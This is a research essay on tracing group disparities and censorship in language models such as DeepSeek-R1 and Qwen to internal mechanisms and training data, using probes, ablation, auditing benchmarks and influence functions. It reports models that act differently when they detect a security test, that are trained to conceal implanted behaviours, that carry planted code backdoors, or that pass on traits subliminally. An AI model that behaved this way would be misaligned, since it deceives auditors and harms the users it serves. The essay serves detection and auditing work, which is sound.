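When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A small model might have 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so each list can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and activations from prompts that involve the concept lie further along that direction than those from other prompts. To estimate a direction for the Velt, a researcher averages the activations for prompts that mention them, does the same for matched prompts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

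A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations alone whether a prompt involves the concept. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In ablation, they remove a direction:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), h · v measures how far h extends along v, and α is the strength. In two dimensions, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation with α = 1 gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which no longer extends along v. Researchers can also steer a model by adding some of v, which strengthens the concept.

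Suppose that ablating the Velt direction lowers the coding assistant's flaw rate for Velt clients from 27% to 19%, while ablating random directions leaves it at 27%. Then the assistant must have been using something along the Velt direction when it wrote the worse code.

### A case where the policy is known

Political censorship in Chinese models is a good test case for these methods. Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, so researchers know a policy exists before they look for its mechanism.

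The models' behaviour fits such a policy. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models refuse otherwise identical political requests more often when they concern China than when they concern a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A bias against the government's critics would not by itself explain refusals to help its supporters gather. But Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot show which part of a model's development produced the pattern.

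Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked inside nine openly available models, eight of them Chinese, from five developers. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, half about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang and half about comparable uncontroversial ones. The probes classified every prompt correctly in all nine models. But in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, probes also scored 100% when they were trained to separate food from technology, and when they were trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

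A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same with 48 points, so a perfect score on the training prompts provides almost no evidence.

A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. At each model's best layer, the probes averaged between 93.8% and 100% accuracy, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance on prompts left out of the training. So the models have a general concept of political sensitivity. The lowest average was for a small distilled version of R1, whose probe classified only 75% of the Xinjiang prompts correctly.

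Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, although Microsoft has no obligation to follow the Party line, so having the concept isn't evidence of a policy. Human reviewers read the answers that four of the models gave to political questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B wrote propaganda in 94% of its answers and the distilled DeepSeek model in 78%. The Chinese model GLM-4 was accurate in 88% of its answers, and Phi mostly evaded the questions. Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned link between recognising a concept and responding to it in a particular way.

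### What ablation changed

Frank tested whether the models use the concept by ablating the political direction in four of them, and reports that three then gave accurate answers. The published counts support a weaker claim. In the pooled sample, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the ablation and 17 of 32 after it. Refusals fell to zero, but from only 2 in 48 prompts for the DeepSeek model, 3 for Phi and 5 for GLM-4. Ablating an unrelated sentiment direction in Phi raised its refusals from 3 to 7, a larger change than the drop from 3 to 0 after ablating the political direction.

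Qwen3-8B was the exception among the four. It refused nearly all prompts about Tiananmen before Frank ablated a direction estimated from such prompts, and none afterward. But it then made up most of its answers, for example by describing Pearl Harbor instead, and only about 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the policy and the knowledge of the event lie along the same direction. The strength of the ablation may also have contributed to the errors. In the published formula, α = 1 removes the component along v and α = 2 reverses it, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. Ablating a direction estimated from eight political topics had much less effect, lowering Qwen's refusals from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

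Frank ranks evidence about a model's internals in four levels, which apply just as well to the Velt assistant.

| Level of evidence | Test | What success would show about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | A probe separates the prompts it was trained on | Almost nothing |
| Generalisation | A probe trained on some topics works on others | It has a general concept of the Velt |
| Intervention | Ablating the direction changes the code | It uses that concept when it writes code |
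| Failure analysis | Researchers study what goes wrong after ablation | Whether the direction carries a policy, knowledge about the Velt, or both |

In a preliminary test on one model, Frank also found a direction for gender stereotypes, but ablating it changed nothing. The test used only eight stereotyped prompts and eight neutral ones, which is too small a sample to settle much. Still, the result is a reminder that a model may represent a stereotype without acting on it.

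Frank also warns that counting refusals can miss censorship. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1 of 16 political prompts in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 4, and two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none, while an AI judge's score for how closely the answers followed the Party line rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. A fall from four refusals to none is weak evidence of a trend, and AI judges in the study flagged political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did. But the warning also applies to code, because an auditor who checks only whether a model refuses Uyghur clients will miss flaws in the programs it writes for them.

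### A feature for following the Party line

Researchers can estimate a direction only for a concept they already have in mind, but sparse features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. To find these features, researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, which is also a direction, and researchers guess what it stands for by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

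Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a dictionary of features that covers two models and reserves some entries for each. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama, one of the entries reserved for Qwen was a feature they call "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen answer with propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The feature appeared each time they retrained the dictionary, whereas features for narrower subjects, such as the status of Hong Kong, sometimes did not.

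They found a similar feature in a distilled DeepSeek model by comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. This finding is not fully independent, because DeepSeek made that model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a newer R1's answers, and the feature may have come from Alibaba.

One of Qwen's features responded to text about Falun Gong, but steering it had no consistent effect, so it probably played little part in Qwen's behaviour. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model produced text declaring the United States superior. No law requires Meta to promote that view, and Llama could easily have learned it from ordinary American web pages, so a feature that favours one country is weak evidence that anyone wanted it there. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether their features came from explicit training or from accidents of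 the data.

### What survives distillation

Distillation can help separate mechanisms, because the new model may inherit one but not another. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but other models do not treat as unsafe. They counted a response as censored if R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either refused or gave a stock pro-China answer. Stock answers made up 97.3% of the cases.

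R1's refusals of Falun Gong coding requests look different, because CrowdStrike found that R1 produced a detailed plan in its reasoning before declining. R1 may therefore have more than one mechanism for withholding help.

DeepSeek post-trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, but V3 censored only about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 censors. Even on a new set of questions, though, in 86 of 96 categories R1 censored more than 90% of them. Post-training therefore probably introduced much of R1's censorship.

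The six distilled models that DeepSeek released with R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts, and the largest Llama version had the lowest rate. Yet CrowdStrike found biases in that same model that were often stronger than R1's. If both results are right, whatever worsens the code can operate without the mechanism that produces stock answers, so a single political filter cannot explain both the worse code and the stock answers.

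However, Naseh and colleagues would not have counted an answer as censorship if it followed the Party line in the model's own words. In Frank's study, 78% of the small distilled model's Chinese answers contained propaganda, but Naseh and colleagues found a censorship rate of only 0.29% for the same model. Its slant may not come from R1, since DeepSeek built it from a Qwen model, and Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda even more often.

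Naseh and colleagues also showed that a few examples can install censorship. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests were largely unaffected. A model with no earlier exposure to the Party line might have needed more examples. The censorship also spread to other political topics, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its answers to those questions were not necessarily wrong, but nobody had trained it to treat science questions differently, so the change was a small policy side effect.

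### What each origin predicts

If R1 does write worse code for Tibetans, a narrow mechanism might link the group's name to flawed code and affect little else. Or the name might activate a general feature for disapproval or bad character, like those researchers have linked to emergent misalignment. That feature could then affect other behavior as well as code.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up study by Frank, found narrow routes in three small language models, tracing their refusals partly to a few components. One component responds to sensitive content, and later ones strengthen the signal to refuse. The study covered both political censorship and refusals of harmful requests. Two of the models came from Microsoft and Google, which for ordinary safety reasons train models to refuse harmful requests, so a compact mechanism is not a sign of bad intent.

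The four origins nevertheless make different mechanisms likely.

| Origin | Mechanism to expect | Would the base model already have the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | A narrow route from the group's name to security flaws | Probably not |
| Policy side effect | General disapproval, which also harms other tasks | Probably not |
| Inherited correlation | Disapproval learned from hostile articles, or a narrow link learned from poor code | Yes, if it came from web pages |
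| Outside planting | A narrow route, perhaps tied to particular words | Yes, if the planted pages were in the pretraining data |

Every row has exceptions. A company could deliberately harm a group by making its model hostile to that group, and purchased demonstrations could carry an inherited correlation into post-training.

The existing hints about R1 are inconsistent. When gersonkroiz and a colleague gave R1 ordinary programming problems, it solved them even for a company that promoted Falun Gong. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This looks like a reaction to anything that sounds bad enough, and it is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's report that R1 refused 45% of Falun Gong requests.

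Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* describes an experiment that suggests R1 has a specific list of forbidden topics. The researchers began R1's reasoning with a statement that its training forbade certain topics, and R1 continued with a list that included Falun Gong, Tibetan independence and "Uighur separatists". The list may only be a plausible continuation of that statement, and Bau Lab cautions that the link between these lists and the model's behaviour is not yet fully understood.

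### A test for DeepSeek-R1

Researchers could use the methods above to distinguish these mechanisms in R1, but they would first need a larger audit to confirm that the model writes worse code for Tibetan clients.

They would then estimate three directions from prompts unrelated to programming. The first would separate Tibet from other mountainous regions, such as the Alps. The second would separate politically sensitive questions about China from comparable questions about other countries. The third would capture disapproval in general, and they could estimate it by comparing fraud gangs with charities. Each direction would have to work on topics that were not used to estimate it.

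Finally, the researchers would ablate one direction at a time while R1 wrote code for Tibetans, Uyghurs, Islamic State and clients in the Alps.

| What the ablations do | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Only ablating the Tibet direction closes the gap for Tibetans | A narrow route from Tibet to flawed code |
| Ablating the political direction closes the gaps for Tibetans and Uyghurs, but not for Islamic State | A shared mechanism for subjects that are sensitive in China |
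| Ablating the disapproval direction closes all three gaps | General disapproval |
| Ablating random directions closes the gaps too | A general disturbance, which reveals nothing about the mechanism |

Ablating the Tibet direction would probably close the gap for Tibetans whatever the mechanism, because R1 would no longer represent where the client was. Ablating the other two directions is therefore a better test of the mechanism. The researchers should also strengthen disapproval while R1 writes code for a client in the Alps. If the code gets worse, disapproval is enough to cause flaws, which CrowdStrike's explanation assumes but nobody has demonstrated.

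Researchers could find out when the gap appeared by repeating the coding tasks on two other models that DeepSeek has released. V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath R1, only continues text, so they would have to give it the beginning of a program with a comment naming the client. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations or safety labels. If R1-Zero has the gap, R1's safety labels cannot be its only source. If only R1 has it, the demonstrations and labels become the most likely sources.

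No published study appears to have run this test. The closest work examined how small distilled models answer political questions, not the code they write. R1 itself has 671 billion weights, which makes experiments on its activations expensive. The largest distilled Llama model would be a more practical place to start, since CrowdStrike reported the bias in that model too.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a check that needs no candidate direction. They make many tiny changes to a model's weights and record how well each altered version predicts particular answers. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the predictions for both tend to improve or worsen together. In tests on language models with planted triggers, the method distinguished triggered answers from normal ones almost perfectly without any examples of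 the trigger.

Researchers could use this method to compare R1's flawed programs for Tibetans with the flawed programs it writes for everyone else. If the predictions are correlated, the word "Tibet" probably makes R1's usual mistakes more common. If they aren't, a separate mechanism is causing the flaws. But the method also flags inputs that are merely unusual, so a flag would not show that anyone had planted something in the model.

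### Scoring auditors against a known truth

Nobody outside DeepSeek can check an explanation of R1 against the truth, so researchers learn how far to trust their methods by implanting hidden behaviours in models and testing whether auditors can find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 Llama models one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. Each behaviour appears in four models with different training.

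The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a suspect model and then submitted ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model. With the most effective tool, which used another AI model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped modestly on some of the easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

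In one of the behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, and none of the tools that worked on activations helped. Testing from outside can miss behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. Making the model write the user's side of a conversation worked better. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with this clue the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. The same method might expose a coding assistant whose demonstrations had included thousands of requests from Velt clients.

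These scores may overstate the auditors' ability. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely, as a side effect of a policy might.

The benchmark also cannot measure how well anyone infers intent, because the researchers implanted every behaviour on purpose. Measuring that would require models with the same gap in code quality but different training histories. One might have learned from sabotaged demonstrations, another from hostile political answers, and a third from real web pages that nobody had selected to cause harm. Auditors would then try to identify how each model had been trained. If they did no better than chance, claims about R1's origins based only on its internals would deserve very little weight.

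### The same mechanism by design or by accident

Even a very specific trigger can arise by accident. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors", words that nobody planted but that change a model's output as a planted trigger would. StarCoder, a model for programming, correctly summarised one function as closing an item, but wrongly summarised it as opening a project after the researchers changed the name "id" in the code to "jupyter_eid". In CodeBERT, a model that searches for code, changing "path" to "filename" moved an insecure example from sixth place in the results to second. Finding an equally narrow link between "Tibet" and missing password checks in R1 would therefore not prove sabotage.

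Inspecting a model also cannot always show whether someone intended the harm, however good the tools become. Suppose a saboteur writes 3,000 programs without password checks for Velt clients, and a careless company buys 3,000 identical programs from beginners. If both train the same starting model on these programs in exactly the same way, they end up with the same weights. The saboteur's purpose affected the model only through the choice of training examples.

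Some mechanisms would still make an accident much less plausible. The Velt assistant might, for example, contain a component that restores the password checks whenever a prompt resembles a standard security test. Accidental training effects can also depend on context, but this one would be so useful to a saboteur that investigators should search thoroughly for the training examples that produced it and try to find out who added them.

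## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

If the Velt assistant did restore its password checks whenever a prompt looked like a security test, investigators would want to find the training examples that produced this behaviour. The same search makes sense for any group disparity, because a model's behaviour comes from its training. The four possible origins differ mainly in which examples the training included and who put them there. Training-data attribution methods estimate which examples caused a given behaviour.

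### Retraining without the suspect examples

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples, change nothing else, and see whether the disparity disappears. Suppose investigators at the imaginary coding company suspect 3,000 programs that a contractor wrote for Velt organisations. They train a new assistant without those programs and repeat the audit. If the flaw rate for Velt clients falls from 27% to 19%, matching the rate for everyone else, then the programs caused the gap.

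Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models because details such as the order of the examples are random. The investigators therefore need several runs with the programs and several without. They should also try removing 3,000 unrelated examples, in case any cut of that size changes the result. Removing the programs leaves the assistant with less practice at serving Velt clients, so it would help to train a version with repaired copies of the programs instead. If the gap closes in that version too, the flaws caused it.

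Retraining can also lead investigators to rule out data they should suspect. Suppose hostile web pages and the company's safety labels would each be enough to cause the whole gap. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both. The investigators would have to remove both and then add each back on its own.

This may be a common problem. The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to stop a model from telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern". The researchers used various attribution methods to choose 10% of the documents and removed them, but the model used the phrase just as often. For most of the behaviours they studied, no method beat removing documents at random. They had more success finding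 a batch of harmful examples that they had mixed into harmless data. A disparity that affects a few named groups might be closer to that easier case, but nobody has shown this for a model like R1.

Retraining also takes so much compute that nobody can retrain a large model once for each of a million examples. Investigators therefore need a way to pick out the examples that may have caused the behaviour using less compute.

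### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would differ if the developer had removed an example from its training data. Statisticians invented them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive the formula by considering how the model's weights would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

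Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts it. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε:

minimise (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

The gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes that shows how a quantity changes as each weight increases. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

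(1/n) × Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × ∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε rises slightly above zero, the weights have to shift to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast they shift:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slopes of the average loss change as the weights move. Finally, let φ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the assistant omits a password check. Multiplying the gradient of φ by the shift in the weights gives the influence of z on the behaviour:

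influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the behaviour is (1/n) × ∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

The example's gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that push into a movement, which is large in directions where the average loss would barely rise and small where it would rise steeply. The behaviour's gradient, ∇φ, picks out the part of the movement that affects the behaviour. An example that changes the weights a lot still has no influence on Velt clients' code if that code doesn't depend on the weights it changes.

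A toy model has a single weight, w, which is also the flaw score of the code it writes for Velt clients. It learns from three programs, two secure ones with a score of 0 and a flawed one with a score of 0.9. The loss on a program with score y is (w − y)², so training sets w to the average score, 0.3. The behaviour of interest is w itself, so ∇φ is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2, so H⁻¹ is 0.5.

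| Example removed | Gradient, 2(w − y) | Estimated change in w | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the secure programs | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| The flawed program | −1.2 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The estimates rank the programs correctly but understate each effect by a third, because removing one of three programs is a large change. With 3,000 programs, the error from removing one would be negligible.

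### Why the estimates can be wrong

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Researchers can adjust the Hessian so that the formula still gives a result, but that result no longer estimates the effect of removing the example.

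The Hessian is also enormous. With R1's 671 billion weights, it would have about 4.5 × 10²³ entries, so researchers use approximations. The crudest ignores the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are.

Scores for individual examples can also miss the effect of a group of similar ones. If 3,000 programs all lack password checks, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they cause the gap. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns of this problem, and also that a score may not predict how much the model would change if it were retrained without the example. The study checked its estimates by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, which would be infeasible with large models.

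Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the training data behind a behaviour when researchers already know which data that is. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For patterns like "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. The best figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%, and 35% for facts. When the fact linked two things, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of them.

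Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, but the researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". A search for the cause of the Velt assistant's flawed code might similarly return pages that only mention the Velt.

To get these results, they scored each training sentence by how much more it favoured a correct test sentence than an almost identical incorrect one. Investigators of a disparity could do something similar with the prompts from a paired-prompt audit, which differ only in the group. They could look for training examples that make flaws more likely for Velt clients but not for others.

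Newer methods also try to account for randomness in training. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method reliably detects planted examples that steer a Llama model's opinions. An influence score is still best treated as a reason to retrain the model without the example, because only retraining shows whether the example mattered.

### Which bad examples matter most

Researchers have mostly tested attribution on emergent misalignment, where they know which examples are bad and retraining is feasible. Kowal and colleagues changed the formula to rank examples by their effect on a concept inside the model instead of on a single answer. They replaced φ with the model's activation along a direction that represents the concept, such as "evil". They had found this direction with methods like the probes described earlier.

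*Concept Influence* tested its method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half sound and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistaken arithmetic. The researchers then ranked the training examples by score, removed the highest or lowest, trained again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. The method predicted the effect of removal better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The full insecure-code dataset hardly affected the evil score, which stayed near 1 on a 100-point scale, but a small subset chosen for its influence raised it to around 10, according to a summary of the paper by the research group FAR.AI.

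Scoring 1,000 examples took almost 20 minutes, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept took 57 seconds. It often worked about as well, but sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, which look nothing like evil.

An investigator using this method has to choose the concept first, and the choice can bias the result. Ranking the Velt company's data by its effect on disapproval will put hostile articles at the top, even if the real cause is a batch of beginners' code. It would be safer to rank the data by several concepts and retrain without the top examples from each list.

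In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all bad examples do equal damage. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After this training, about 45% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and trained 12 models for each way.

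| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| The most influential | About 40% |
| The least influential | Almost 55% |

Removing the most influential fifth of the data helped only a little, probably because the rest was more than enough to cause the misalignment. Training on 5% of the data had about the same effect as training on all of it. If a company shows that its model still writes bad code for a group after deleting the worst examples, this does not prove that those examples were harmless.

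The scores did not match how harmful the examples looked. Removing the fifth of the examples that an AI safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the correlation was moderate, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for why some examples mattered more. An inspector who reads the training data and picks out the examples that look most harmful could therefore easily miss the most influential ones.

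The most damaging examples also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Investigators therefore can't rely on a cheaper model to identify which examples affected R1.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the harmful parts within each example. Using 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice, they measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each token. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. In a Llama model, these tokens were rarely medical terms. Many were words that expressed unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

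They then trained a small Llama model on the same text, but gave it no training signal for the top 40% of tokens. Only 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they excluded a random 40% instead. Qwen models showed a similar drop, but their link to words of certainty was much weaker. The exact figures could be misleading, because Masud and Parvez trained only one model for each condition and the top tokens carried more of the training signal than random ones.

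This method is difficult to apply to flawed programs because a missing password check, for example, contains no tokens to score. The evidence would have to come from the code that appears where the check should have been.

### What each origin would leave in the data

The four origins would usually leave different kinds of examples behind.

| Origin | Examples that would matter most | Likely result of removing them |
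|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Programs for the group with flaws that other clients' programs lack | The gap closes, but the model's opinion of the group stays the same |
| Policy side effect | Answers about the group's beliefs or politics, with no code in them | The gap and the disapproval both shrink |
| Inherited correlation | Web pages from many unrelated sources, or a dataset that nobody checked | The gap shrinks gradually as more pages go |
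| Outside planting | Similar files from one outside source | The gap closes after the removal of a few files |

Behaviour planted by an outsider should be the easiest to trace. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, hid 20 files with a planted vulnerability among 80,000 clean ones and trained a code-completion model on all of them. Their program, CodeTracer, starts from a single unsafe completion. A language model describes the vulnerability, a search tool retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file contains the same vulnerability.

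CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files across eight kinds of attack, at a cost of 33 cents per completion. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. But in one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000, and these made up about two thirds of all the files it flagged. The researchers also assume that every completion they trace comes from an attack, so the method can't distinguish a malicious programmer from a careless one who made the same mistake.

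A search for similar code would be of little use against a policy side effect. If the damage came from training answers that call the Velt faith dangerous, the search would find no similar code. Influence functions could in principle find those answers, because they compare effects on the weights rather than the content of the text. No published study appears to have used them to trace a group disparity to its training data.

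Inherited correlations can come from small parts of the data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose developer, Ai2, has released all of its post-training data. The model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models, and the researchers traced this to 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity in a dataset of 940,000. It also tends to write unwanted code when a request uses formal language. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single collection of coding tasks.

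The researchers confirmed one such trace by retraining. Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date. Its training data contained about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that rejected the premise. Models trained with fewer of these answers, or with extra examples of true inventions, made the mistake less often. A disparity that comes from a few hundred examples could therefore still be an accident.

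Some origins of a behaviour are harder to confirm than others because testing them requires more expensive retraining. To test a batch of demonstrations or safety labels, a developer can start from the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. Properly testing the effect of web pages means repeating pretraining, which costs far more. Investigators with a limited budget will therefore find it easier to confirm a cause in post-training, but they should not treat that ease as evidence that the cause was there.

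### When the data looks clean

Reading the training data can fail to reveal the source of a behaviour even if every example is available. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a model that preferred owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that filtering out every visible reference to the trait did not prevent the transfer.

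Hadley and Gultepe argue that the first model's preference slightly changes its choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, not through any meaning hidden in the numbers. A student with the same connections moves towards the same preference when it learns to imitate the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights that both models started from. The noise should have weakened the effect if the signal depended on meaningful associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

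Suppose the Velt company trains a model to distrust the Velt, then has it write a million answers to maths problems for training the next version. Nobody who reads those answers will find anything about the Velt, but the next version may still inherit the distrust. This could be a policy side effect or deliberate targeting, depending on why the company trained the first model that way. Even if retraining without the maths answers closed the gap, an investigator could not explain the link without knowing which model wrote them. Hadley and Gultepe make the same point about correct traces in general.

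The trait may not need to pass through text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned only from its own answers and the scores another model gave them, yet it still picked up traits from the scoring model. R1's helpfulness reward came from an earlier DeepSeek model's judgments, so R1 could in principle have picked up a preference in a similar way.

Subliminal learning may not explain every case. It works mainly when both models start from the same base, according to Nature Asia, and the researchers who discovered it caution that most of the traits they tested were simple, such as favourite animals. Nobody has shown that it can transmit something as specific as writing insecure code for one group. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights.

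This kind of transfer needs a shared base, and the distilled Llama model has a different base from R1. If the Llama model's biases did come from R1, they probably passed through something that a reader could find in R1's answers.

Comparing weights may help when reading the training data does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses only the change in a student model's weights to identify traits the student has acquired. Outsiders could calculate the same kind of change between R1 and its base model. But the study examined small LoRA add-ons that carried one trait, whereas R1's post-training changed many things at once.

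### From the cause to the reason

Suppose the company retrains its assistant and finds that the contractor's 3,000 programs caused the entire gap. The company still wouldn't know whether anyone intended it, because a saboteur and a careless buyer can choose identical programs. To find out, an investigator has to learn who selected the programs, what instructions they had, and whether anyone tested the effect.

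In the contract, the company might have asked for working websites at the lowest price, or it might have asked the contractor to leave out authentication. If the instructions were innocent, the next step is to check whether the contractor followed them. If the company gave the same instructions for all clients and only the Velt programs came back without password checks, there is reason to suspect the contractor or its staff.

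Even a dataset designed to change a model's behaviour may have an innocent purpose. The 250 answers that led Tülu 3 to deny true facts belonged to a collection of about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less willing to agree with false claims. Its creators deliberately taught the model to contradict users, but they did not want it to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Similarly, if safety labels about Falun Gong turned out to have caused R1's insecure code, that effect could have been unintended.

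Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that current post-training methods give developers little visibility into what a model learns from its data, so accidental correlations can go unnoticed. A developer's own experiments can show whether it noticed one. Companies often decide whether to use a dataset by training one model with it and one without. If the Velt company ran such a comparison, saw that the programs raised the flaw rate for Velt clients by 8 points, and used them anyway, it knew about the harm. But if the comparison measured only average performance across all clients, the records would support the company's claim that it never noticed.

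### Who can run these tests

Most of the successful traces come from open models such as OLMo and Tülu 3, or from experiments in which the researchers supplied the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 2. During preference training, the model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire identified the training examples responsible, and retraining without them reduced the behaviour significantly.

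Developers can trace a behaviour to its training data in their own closed models. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. Outsiders can't do the same for R1 without its training data.

They can search a public dataset instead, but this gives much weaker evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) wanted to know where four open models had acquired the internal features that make them act maliciously. They didn't have the models' pretraining data, so they searched a million web documents from another model's training mix. The documents that activated the features most strongly included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse.

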